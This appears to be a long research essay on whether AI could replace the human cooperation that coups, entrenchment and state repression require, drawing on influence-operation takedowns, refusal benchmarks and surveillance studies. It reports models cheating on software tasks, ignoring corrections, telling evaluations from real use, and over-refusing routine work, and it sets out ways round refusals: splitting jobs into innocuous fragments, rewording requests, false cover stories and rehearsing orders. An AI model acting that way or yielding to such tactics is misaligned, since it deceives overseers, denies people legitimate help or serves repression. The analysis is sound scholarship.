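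The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes their greatest success. They impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles in the Second World War. A Polish news outlet covered one event, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. People came up with the idea, and it worked because they deceived teachers and journalists.

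AI did not much reduce the number of people whose cooperation this operation needed. The Russians got that cooperation by deception, as states did long before ChatGPT. Employees who believed the think tank was real had no chance to refuse to work for Russian intelligence. AI may even have made the operators less trustworthy to their own bosses. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators asked ChatGPT to find events in the target countries that they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them.

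The Iranian operators relied on AI more. They invented seven Western journalists, gave ChatGPT drafts in English to edit for particular publications, and had it write the emails offering the articles to editors. About a dozen outlets published nearly 100 articles. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago to write English that legitimate outlets accepted. The operators already had the message and the drafts. ChatGPT gave them a good editor, and the work took very few people.

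Operations that left more of the work to AI seem to have had less effect. In Bangladesh, one man ran a program that produced at least 1,500 invented headlines and 300 false stories in support of the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign spread beyond the accounts that carried it. In Kenya, a single account used Claude to turn talking points into batches of 50 posts. Anthropic writes that the operator had decided the core messages before he used Claude, and it concluded that the campaign failed to reach any real people. By contrast, OpenAI rated the Russian campaign five on a six-point scale of impact, the highest rating it has given an operation it disrupted.

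These cases are too few and too different to show that automation makes propaganda less effective. The companies also see only the operations they catch on their own models. Still, the most effective campaign depended on a good deception and on people's work, and more text would not have replaced either.

One Chinese case comes close to a direct test of whether the AI has to supply the plan. *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official’s use of ChatGPT* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes an operation against dissidents abroad that appears to have involved hundreds of operators and thousands of fake accounts. A law enforcement official asked ChatGPT for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister, partly by stirring up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused, but in late October 2025, as she took office, hashtags attacking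 her and complaining about the tariffs appeared on a forum for Japanese artists.

The match suggests, but does not prove, that the official's colleagues posted them anyway, without ChatGPT's plan. They could have written their own plan or asked another model for one. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such operators may use different models at different stages. ChatGPT's refusal to plan seems to have hindered this operation very little, because hundreds of people were already doing the work.

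### What each form of the danger needs from AI

The table rates nine things an AI workforce might need when a person supplies the goal and the strategy. "Vital" means the plan would probably fail without it, "useful" means it saves people or time, and "minor" means people can easily supply it or do without it.

| What the AI needs | Coup | Entrenchment | State misuse | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
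| Reliability | Vital | Useful | Useful | Checkpoint arithmetic; Claude's false findings |
| Obedience | Vital | Vital | Useful | The refused plan against Takaichi; otherwise argument |
| Number of copies | Minor | Vital | Useful | Ten soldiers in Ghana; the size of state workforces |
| Reading mass data | Minor | Useful | Vital for mass surveillance | Iranian monitoring of opposition accounts |
| Access to institutional systems | Vital | Vital | Useful | The GTG-1002 intrusions; otherwise argument |
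| Control of physical force | Vital where soldiers would refuse | Useful | Minor online, useful for arrests | Martial law in Seoul; Russian prosecutions |
| Secrecy | Vital | Minor | Useful | Operators whom their own ChatGPT records exposed |
| Task planning | Useful | Useful | Useful | GTG-1002; supervisor arithmetic |
| Strategic planning | Minor for open loyalty, vital for flexible secret loyalty | Useful | Minor | The plan against Takaichi; otherwise argument |

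The evidence is best for state misuse, because companies have seen governments use AI in this way. Anthropic found that an Iranian unit had used Claude to analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts and pick 39 opposition accounts to monitor. Reading that many posts would once have taken many analysts, but choosing whom to persecute required no planning from the AI.

The evidence on coups is mostly past coups carried out by people, plus argument about what would change if machines replaced them. Reliability is vital in a coup because the plotter has little time to retry. President Yoon had about two and a half hours, and a robot that misread its orders at the door could have left him without control of the building. A president entrenching himself over ten years has time to correct his AI's mistakes.

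State misuse is rated as needing less obedience from the AI because officials can take a refused job to another model or do it themselves. Plotters who rely on robots have no such alternative during a coup. Access is also easier for a ministry, which can connect its AI to its own databases, while a plotter outside the government may have to break into the army's systems. GTG-1002's successes show that AI can help with intrusions, but the group succeeded against only a handful of its 30 targets, which does not suggest that an outsider could count on taking control of an army.

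Current AI helps a plotter least with secrecy. The Russian operators and the Chinese official recorded much of their own activity in ChatGPT, where OpenAI's investigators could read it. A plotter who asks a company's model for help risks the company finding out about the plot. He could avoid this by running an openly available model on his own computers, and the head of an AI company might be able to keep investigators away from his own records. Secrecy matters less to a leader who entrenches himself by openly replacing officials.

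Strategic planning is the hardest entry to rate because the need for it depends heavily on how the principal controls the AI. An AI with a flexible secret loyalty needs more of it than an openly loyal one, because nobody is there to order another attempt if the first fails. The need in entrenchment is intermediate, since a leader has years to use good advice but can also get it from people.

### What a poor planning score leaves open

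Models that perform very differently when tested unattended can be almost equally useful to a supervisor. In the 40-step job, a model that gets 95% of steps right finishes unattended 13% of the time. One that gets 90% right finishes 1.5% of the time, and one that gets 80% right almost never does. If a supervisor checks each step and has failed steps redone, the same models need about 42, 44 and 50 attempts in total. A developer who tested only unattended work might conclude that the weakest model was harmless, although a police ministry that checked each step would need only about a fifth more attempts with it than with the strongest.

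A more informative test would have people and AI do a realistic job together, such as compiling files from messy records, and measure the hours of human work per finished file. It would also record how often the supervisors missed a mistake, and whether they needed rare skills or could learn the job in a week. Their skills matter because a ruler can replace people with ordinary skills if they refuse. Separate tests would be needed to find out whether the AI would carry out an unlawful order.

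A poor planning score is most reassuring about flexible secret loyalty, because a model that loses track of a long job is unlikely to serve a hidden principal for months without exposing them. But further training may remove this reassurance. In *ACPBench* (2024), a later set of formal planning tasks, a small model given extra training on the tasks did about as well as much larger ones. The result may not carry over to secret loyalty, because formal tasks are easier to train on than politics. Even so, a developer who relied on a low score would need to repeat the test whenever somebody trained the model further.

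## Whether AI obeys orders that people would refuse

Researchers have begun to test whether AI carries out orders that people refuse. In the most careful comparison so far, people and machines received the same instructions, but the study concerned cheating for small sums of money, which is far less serious than firing on a crowd.

### Cheating on somebody else's behalf

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments on people who hand a task to someone or something else. In the first, 597 participants watched ten rolls of a die on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Of those who reported for themselves, 95% were honest. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program. About 75% asked for honest reports when they had to write down what the program should report for each number,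 but about 15% did when they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The results were similar in a second experiment, which let 801 people choose whether to delegate.

Vague orders made it easier for people to ask for cheating. Police software could make abuse easier for officials in the same way, since a minister can raise its sensitivity without telling anyone to arrest innocent people.

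In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and 975 others acted as their agents and earned money for following them. When the instruction was to cheat as much as possible, about half of these human agents refused. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such instructions, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. A fourth study replaced the die with a tax return, on which every undeclared dollar took money from the Red Cross. Across the two studies, people carried out about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, while the models carried out about 60% in the tax study and 95% with the die.

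All four models date from 2023 or 2024. Like Milgram's volunteers, the human agents risked little by refusing. More people would obey in an army, so the gap between people and machines would probably be narrower there.

Köbis and colleagues also tested whether added messages would stop the models from cheating. They wrote three, ranging from a general remark about fairness to a ban on misreporting the die roll. They put each message either in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any request, or at the end of the request. GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating whichever message it received. In the die task, the three newer models usually kept cheating unless the ban came at the end of the request. A ministry running its own AI would write both the system prompt and the requests, so the official whom the ban is meant to restrain could leave it out.

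In another experiment, participants chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A ruler comparing several models could likewise pick a dishonest one.

### Requests to help with repression

Some newer models reliably refuse openly repressive requests. In March 2026, political scientist Andy Hall tested five models for *The Dictatorship Eval*, using 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments. In some, an AI company hides faults from inspectors or targets its critics. Other AI models scored each answer out of 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as resistance.

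When Hall asked directly, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every request and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80%. When Hall spread requests over several messages, Claude and GPT-5.4 still resisted them all, but Grok resisted much less and DeepSeek complied with everything.

Hall then asked for routine programming work on software whose code made its repressive purpose obvious. All five models did almost everything he asked, and they objected in only a few cases. GPT-5.4 had refused to design a system that would disrupt protests and identify their organisers by their faces, but it fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged "a significant concern" about one job and did it anyway. Most of the work in a repressive state is of this routine kind,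 so the worry these results raise outweighs the reassurance from the refusals.

Anthropic has since started using Hall's test to train and evaluate its models. According to Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, Claude Opus 4.8 did better on it than earlier versions. Hall wants new scenarios that developers cannot see in advance, because a model that has trained on a test may do well on it without refusing similar requests elsewhere. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post about a later run with 20 models, reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none.

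Compliance varied by developer in other tests too. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never agreed to argue for extreme causes such as radicalisation, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any such request. An exploratory study, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), found that ChatGPT complied with 8 of 18 requests about disinformation and censorship, its lowest rate for any category. One answer declined to help suppress dissidents, then described how a system for doing so would work.

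*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, with requests that mentioned no illegal methods. On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests that gave the user power without taking it from anyone, 14.5% of those that took power from someone else without giving the user any, and 23.6% of those that transferred power from someone else to the user. Refusals of such transfers rose from 13.8% when one person lost power to 41.3% when a whole society did. But average refusal rates across all three kinds of request ranged from 1% to 35% depending on the model, so a user could easily find one that helps.

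It is harder to say how many of these requests a model should refuse, since a mayor who wants to take budget powers from the city council may be within his rights. Martorell and colleagues also had the models answer without step-by-step reasoning, and a preliminary check on eight models suggests that reasoning makes models refuse less often.

### Refusals that protect rulers

A model can also refuse to help people who might resist. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the country. The Chinese models were much more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. They were also less likely to help people organise than to help them express an opinion, even when the planned gathering was peaceful and supported the government. Censors in China have long tolerated some criticism while suppressing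 posts that could lead to collective action.

American models can also refuse to write criticism of governments without any government asking them to. *An Export We Don't Want*, a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that models refused 34% of requests for material critical of governments that restrict such speech, compared with 14% for governments that permit it. PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude would write a pamphlet criticising President Trump or King Charles III, but declined to write one about China's leader, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand.

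An AI model that refuses many requests can help a ruler as easily as hinder him. An opposition movement may need AI for leaflets, translations and legal advice, and a cautious model could refuse to help its members while still maintaining the police database.

### What these tests leave out

A model that refuses a whole job may still do every part of it. Suppose it refuses 95% of the time when asked openly to do the job. If the ruler's staff divide the job into 20 tasks that each look routine, and the model has an independent 1% chance of refusing each one, the probability that it does all 20 is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Human clerks can also work on a fragment without knowing what it is for, but they may find out from colleagues and neighbours.

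The person giving the orders can also lie about their purpose. The operators behind the GTG-1002 break-ins told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Testers cannot check how a model responds to every such story somebody might invent.

Tests of the public version also miss the helpful-only models that companies use internally. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 confirms that one existed during that model's training. Hall writes that the head of an AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's guardrails, so his test cannot measure what such a person could do. A state could also retrain an openly released model until it stopped refusing.

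Even a public model's behavior depends on its instructions. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the system prompt used on Anthropic's website than when outside programmers accessed it without one. In *AuAu*, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) gave 17 models a simple system prompt with authoritarian content, and 15 began to promote more authoritarian views. Promoting such views is a much smaller step than locking up an opponent, but both results suggest that whoever writes the system prompt has considerable influence over what the model will do.

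Models may also recognise when they are being tested. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that this model could often tell an evaluation from real use, even when it did not say so. That would matter if the model refused orders in tests but obeyed them when used by a ministry, although nobody has shown that it does.

Finally, a refusal by AI hinders a ruler much less than a refusal by a person. An officer who refuses has to be replaced, knows what he was asked to do, and may encourage others to refuse. If a model refuses, the official can reword the request and try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, there is about an 88% chance that at least one of 20 attempts will succeed. The official can also secretly test the order on the model thousands of times in simulation before he needs it carried out, which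 can make him far more confident of the outcome than a general can be that his soldiers will shoot.

Rehearsal would also help the public if the model refused dependably. Copies of one model given the same instructions behave very similarly, so if a ruler replaced 100 officers with copies of a model that always refused an order, none of the copies would carry it out. A few brave officers among many obedient ones could not guarantee that.

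### Rules meant to restore refusal

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, sets out how Claude should behave. Like Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic worries that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a power grab needs. The constitution therefore says Claude should think of itself as one of those "many hands" and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether somebody is gaining it fairly, whether courts, elections or the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society is one of the few things the constitution forbids absolutely.

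OpenAI's Model Spec rules out using the company's models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic life. It also places OpenAI's own rules above instructions from businesses that use its models, and those businesses' instructions above a user's.

These rules clearly have some effect, given how Claude and GPT-5.4 answered Hall's direct requests. But the companies that write them can change them. Anthropic's constitution also covers only its general models, and the company acknowledges that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. A government is the customer most likely to want a specialised model.

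In a 2025 *Fordham Law Review* article, the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose a different standard, which they call law-following AI: developers should build AI agents to obey the law. As *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) summarises it, such an agent would refuse an illegal act even when the act served the person it worked for. The scholars reason from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Agency law assumes that an employee has his own duty to obey the law, so an employer cannot count on him to carry out an illegal order. In their view, an AI agent with no such duty would give the employer a degree of obedience that the law never meant him to have. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) similarly argues that an agent should be loyal to its principal except where an action would break the law.

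Law has an advantage over a company's values, because it is public and voters have some say in it. But a ruler may have more say than anyone else. Many of the leaders who wore down democracies did much of it through legislation, and an AI that followed the law would have helped them.

Davidson and colleagues want law-following AI alongside other safeguards. They also want independent auditors to search models for secret loyalties, armies to buy AI from several suppliers, and no one person to command all of a country's military AI. For example, suppose one commander has a 10% chance of being willing to join a coup. If the robots move only when at least three of five commanders agree, and each independently has that 10% chance, the probability that enough of them are willing is less than 1%. But if the president appoints all five for their loyalty to him, their decisions are no longer independent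 and the rule may provide very little protection.

Using several suppliers would limit the damage from one compromised model only if the other systems acted against it. Those systems would need authority to defend the legislature, and developers would have to trust them to recognise when it was under attack. Audits may also fail to detect a compromised model. In Lamerton and Roger's paper, narrow secret loyalties went undetected by auditors who could only question the model from outside.

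### When authorities disagree about the law

The declaration of martial law in South Korea on 3 December 2024 is a hard test for any of these rules. The country's constitution lets a president declare martial law in an emergency and lets the National Assembly end it by a majority vote, but President Yoon's decree banned the Assembly's activities. If an AI system guarding the Assembly that night had obeyed its lawful commander, it would have locked the doors, and the vote to end martial law might never have taken place. To obey the constitution instead, it would have needed to work out within about two hours that the president could not lawfully keep lawmakers out, whereas the Constitutional Court took four months to rule on his conduct.

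Telling the system to follow the courts would not have helped, because no court had ruled yet. Telling it to stop work whenever authorities disagreed would have kept it from locking the doors, but anyone could then have disabled the police by starting a legal dispute. Yoon could also still have used any human units that obeyed him.

A short list of forbidden acts would be easier to apply, because the system would not have to decide who was right about the law. Developers could, for example, build the system never to stop a legislature, a court or an electoral commission from meeting, whoever gave the order and whatever reason they offered. Inspectors could test it beforehand with hundreds of invented crises. Plotters might still fake a bomb threat to empty the building. The list would also do little against a president who leaves an electoral commission's seats empty until it cannot meet,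 because nobody has to order the system to stop a meeting.

Developers could also design AI systems to slow down, as the Korean soldiers did. A system could delay any irreversible step, ask for the order in writing and send a copy to the courts and the opposition. In an invasion, that delay might lead to deaths, and an army would object to it. The delay would be much easier to accept in a system that guards buildings or processes arrest warrants.

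### A supplier that refused

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the first big test of whether an AI company can refuse on society's behalf. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company then sought to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. The talks failed, and the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026.

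Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person, and that surveillance on that scale threatens Americans' privacy. Hall quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, calling the company's position an attempt to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." The department also had a practical complaint. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that favours the Pentagon, reports that, according to the court record, Claude refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Anthropic built a separate version, Claude Gov, to do more of this work, but kept its two limits.

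Those refusals probably did society no good, because a system that will not read an intercepted threat is failing at its job. They also gave the department a reason to distrust the limits that served a purpose.

The government had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled one designation unlawful. The law behind it concerns adversaries who might sabotage government systems, and she found that officials had wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a broader law covering anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology.

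ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions. The case depended, the majority said, "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing work the Pentagon considered necessary. The court also rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim, reasoning that the exclusion followed from the contract terms the company had refused. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, and Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

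Judge Lin's ruling still stands, the panel delayed its own ruling, and Anthropic is considering further review. The rest of the federal government may keep using Claude.

Henderson's distinction between open and hidden restrictions matters beyond this case. A company that can build a refusal into military AI could also build in a secret loyalty, so an army has good reason to worry about what its suppliers put into their models. But Anthropic had told the department exactly what its limits were. If courts treat open limits and hidden loyalties as the same kind of risk, a supplier gains no legal advantage by disclosing its limits.

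Neither court ordered Anthropic to drop its limits, so the company was free to refuse, but it could not stop the department from doing the same things with someone else's model. General Xu's refusal in 1989 failed for much the same reason. Refusing also hurt Anthropic, and other companies will have noticed.

The Pentagon has had months to replace Claude, but a plotter who discovers on the night of a coup that his systems will not obey may have two hours to replace them. A built-in refusal is therefore most useful in a sudden crisis. However, the appeals court has given the Pentagon a legal ground for removing models that might refuse, and it could do so long before any crisis begins.

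Buying from several suppliers would also make it easier for the Pentagon to get around any one company's refusal. Suppose each supplier independently has a 70% chance of refusing to help with mass surveillance. With one supplier, the government is refused 70% of the time. With five, all of them refuse only about 17% of the time, and the government needs just one to agree. Using several suppliers to guard against secret loyalties therefore makes open refusal less effective, unless the law imposes the same limits on every supplier. Congress could impose those limits, but it would also have to decide which kinds of mass surveillance should be unlawful. American agencies can already buy many people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, and an AI system that followed the law would help analyse them.

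Hall gives the argument against leaving such decisions to companies. An official who asks AI to streamline content moderation may be running an ordinary public service or building a censor's office, and the model often cannot tell which. If it refused everything that sounded suspicious, it would be useless for most legitimate government work, and private firms would be overruling elected officials. Hall does not consider this argument sufficient, because models that cannot recognise what they are helping to build cannot apply even their makers' published rules. He wants developers to fix that first and let laws and contracts determine what should follow.

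### Subordinates that exceed their orders

A ruler who got AI to stop refusing his orders would still need it to do what he asked and then stop. Current systems do not always do this. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* reports that METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 4.8 gives five examples of the model falling short of human researchers. In three, the model ignored a correction, and in another it failed to follow instructions.

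Opus 4.8 was also somewhat easier than its predecessor to hijack through prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the AI reads. Anthropic says its other safeguards make up for this in practice. A ruler who removed the safeguards to get rid of the refusals might lose this protection, and his opponents could hide instructions in the messages his system was searching.

These faults would be most dangerous to a plotter who needed secrecy. Suppose he has 500 AI agents preparing a coup, and each has a one in a thousand chance per day of doing something nobody ordered that an outsider would notice. Over 30 days he should expect about 15 such incidents, and one might expose him. Ghana's ten coup plotters in 1981 had far fewer opportunities to make a mistake.

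A government that openly represses its people may care as little when an AI system exceeds its orders as it does when people are wrongly listed as suspects. But it is a problem for the ruler if the system exceeds its orders against someone he needs, for example by freezing a general's bank account the week before an election.

Developers have strong commercial reasons to make AI agents more reliable, because customers such as banks do not want agents that ignore corrections. Anthropic reports that reckless and destructive actions fell substantially in Opus 4.8, and that the model also became better at refusing malicious requests. A government that persuaded or forced a developer to supply a version without the refusals would probably keep much of the gain in reliability.

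## What AI has replaced in surveillance, censorship and administration

Several governments were using AI for policing, censorship and administration well before today's language models existed. To punish people for joining a protest, a state has to gather information and identify them from it, decide what to do about them, and enforce the decision. Software now does much of the information gathering and identification. People still do most of the deciding and enforcing, although in some systems they barely look at what they approve.

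### Facial recognition and unrest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition has reduced unrest in China. They took 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020 from a database of events in the news. They also searched nearly 3 million government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies had bought from facial-recognition companies.

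Security agencies bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a figure varies, their purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases just before the unrest were only slightly higher than usual.

It was harder to find out whether the technology worked. Police bought the most facial recognition where they had the most unrest, so a simple comparison might suggest that it causes protests. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people gather but which police can't control. They first identified the weather conditions that went with unrest on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. Then they checked whether weather that favoured unrest led to less of it in prefectures whose police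 had already bought more facial recognition.

Facial recognition did reduce unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in the technology cut the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter, so a spell of weather that would normally bring eight extra incidents would bring about six. Where the police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half, which would leave four. Cameras alone did not suppress unrest, probably because nobody can watch that much footage without software.

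The weather varied randomly, but prefectures chose how much AI to buy, and those that bought more may also have had better-run police. Beraja and colleagues found no similar effect from AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, so the result is less likely to reflect good local government in general. They could not rule out every change within the police. Their basic estimate is only weakly significant (p < 0.10), though it becomes firmer with further controls. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as threats to boycott. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

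Their staffing result is the most direct evidence on whether AI replaces people. A year after a police department bought facial recognition, it hired significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the software does some of the patrol officers' work but that people must analyse what it finds. The purchase may also leave less money for recruits. The average prefecture hired about 59 police a year, so even a sharp fall in hiring would shrink a force slowly.

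Spending on repression also helped fund better software. In the two years after their first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, companies produced about 49% more software products, including products for commercial customers.

### Decisions that take 20 seconds

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems in democracies and autocracies. It examines how each one helps authoritarian practices, not how many staff it saves, but it also describes what people still do.

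| System | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras, United States | Read number plates in more than 6,000 cities | Police search the records and log a reason, often a vague one |
| Facial-recognition vans, United Kingdom | Pick out suspects' faces in real time | Police operators judge when using the vans is proportionate |
| SlimmeCheck, Amsterdam | Flagged possible welfare fraud | City officials shut it down after audits found bias |
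| Lavender, Israeli army in Gaza | Recommended people as military targets | Analysts approved the targets |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, Xinjiang | Combines data on residents and applies rules for detaining them | Officials add reports on residents' religious practices |
| Sfera, Moscow metro | Recognises passengers' faces | Police detain people it identifies |

The Israeli army says that its analysts checked whether Lavender's targets met the criteria of international law. But investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues found that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each name, just long enough to confirm that the target was male. About 10% of the system's identifications were wrong. At that speed, one analyst could approve 10,000 names in about 56 hours of work, and roughly 1,000 of them would be mistakes. Spending an hour on each name would take the analyst more than five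 years, but a staff count would show a human decision-maker in both cases.

Xinjiang's system uses advanced software to gather information about residents, most of all Uyghurs, but then determines whom to detain with simple rules that need very little AI. Sania and colleagues conclude that authoritarian uses of AI do not depend on highly capable models. Their six cases are not a representative sample, because they chose systems with enough public documentation in English. They left the features that might limit abuse for later work. They believe Lavender may no longer be in use.

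### The calibration dilemma

Checking the software's suggestions takes staff, but without checks the state acts on the software's mistakes. Lian wrote *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* with Jason Anastasopoulos, who studies public administration at the University of Georgia. They call the choice of how readily to flag people "the autocrat's calibration dilemma", and they argue that it is especially hard because real opponents are so rare.

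Suppose there are 100 organisers among 1,000,000 people, and software flags 99% of the organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It produces 99 true leads and 9,999 false ones, so only about one flagged person in a hundred is an organiser. If each of the 10,098 leads takes two hours to check and an officer works 150 hours a month, the police need about 135 officers for a month, for work they weren't asked to do before they had the software.

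The arithmetic of rare events depends on the rate of false alarms, so Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they argue that no amount of processing power can change it and that better AI therefore cannot solve the problem. If a second system with the same accuracy checked the 10,098 names, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would leave about 98 organisers and 100 other people. Three officers could look into those in a month. Such a system would be hard to find, because a man who shares a flat with an organiser will look suspicious in phone records, on camera and in bank data.

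Their point that people adapt is harder to answer, because software that was 99% accurate when the police bought it may be much less accurate once citizens leave their phones at home, use coded language or wear masks.

Software is far better at recognising known opponents than at finding unknown ones. Moscow's police have used Sfera to recognise known opponents. According to Sania and colleagues, 141 Moscow residents had been effectively detained by 2022 after Sfera identified them, and many people who had joined earlier protests reported that police arrested them before large holidays. A state that already has good files on its opponents therefore gains much more from AI than one that has to discover who they are.

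Anastasopoulos and Lian expect rulers to swing between flagging too many people and too few, which they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is China's "zero covid" policy, under which an app gave each person a green, yellow or red code that could determine whether they could travel or leave home. The system quarantined people by mistake, often with no workable appeal. After protests spread in November 2022, the government abruptly lifted many restrictions, while still detaining or pressuring some protesters. The example is imperfect because the codes were meant to find infections, and many protesters objected to the lockdowns themselves, which would have angered people even if every code had been correct.

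Good surveillance does not guarantee good decisions. Weber describes how tens of thousands of students in Henan took up cycling 65 kilometres at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng in 2024. The authorities could follow the rides for weeks with cameras and drones, but they let them continue until November, when the cyclists clogged the highway and the authorities abruptly shut the rides down.

### Censorship and its training data

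Censors have more to read than any workforce could manage. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that government agencies and internet companies once relied mainly on human reviewers. By 2023 China had 1.05 billion internet users, and the large platforms had turned to software that scans text, photos and videos as people post them. The software can remove or block posts automatically, and people make the final judgement, particularly in ambiguous cases. Leaked documents on the censorship technology that China exports describe a similar arrangement, in which analysts review the software's alerts and adjust its sensitivity.

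If a billion users each posted one message a day and a reviewer spent five seconds on each message, one reviewer could read 5,760 messages in an eight-hour day, and censors would need roughly 174,000 reviewers to read them all. If software could settle all but one message in a thousand, they would need about 174. But no government or company ever employed 174,000 people to read every message, so software has mostly let the state read far more than it used to, rather than replaced existing reviewers.

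The number of reviewers would rise sharply if the software's predictions became less certain. This could happen because censorship and fear leave the software few examples of dissent to learn from, which Eddie Yang calls the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

Yang tested this with an AI experiment and a dataset on censorship in China. According to his abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the software was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, and its accuracy fell further in crises. In the calculation above, if a crisis raised the share of messages that software could not settle from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the censors would need about 1,740 reviewers instead of 174, probably within days.

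According to Yang, more data of the same kind does not easily fix this, but data from the free world helps. Law is more doubtful, because Chinese users' coded language can look very different from political talk on X or Facebook, and because studies simulating the use of foreign data found that it did not make up for the bias. Both could be right if foreign data improves the software without fully fixing it. The problem may be smaller now, since Yang's results were public by August 2023 and newer language models have been trained on much more text in many languages.

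It is unclear whether AI has saved money, even if it has saved work. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist who wants to encourage dissidents, cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan in 2019 on "stability maintenance", its term for domestic security. That is about 12% more than its official military budget. Law does not think anyone has shown that AI reduced this cost.

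### Software that watches officials

Governments can also use software to monitor their own officials. Zero Trust, the anti-corruption system that Chinese local governments began to drop, was much smaller than its reputation suggests. Chen (2019) reports in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* that the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Party's internal discipline agencies tried it in 30 counties and cities, about 1% of the country's administrative area. They chose poor, remote places, partly to avoid large-scale resistance from officials.

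Zero Trust looked for signs such as a sudden rise in an official's savings, or a relative buying a new car or bidding for a government contract. It calculated how likely the official was to be corrupt and alerted the authorities if the result passed a set level. Most of the 8,700 or so officials it caught from 2012 to early 2019 kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. They made up about 0.6% of the more than 1.4 million people disciplined in Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign over roughly the same period.

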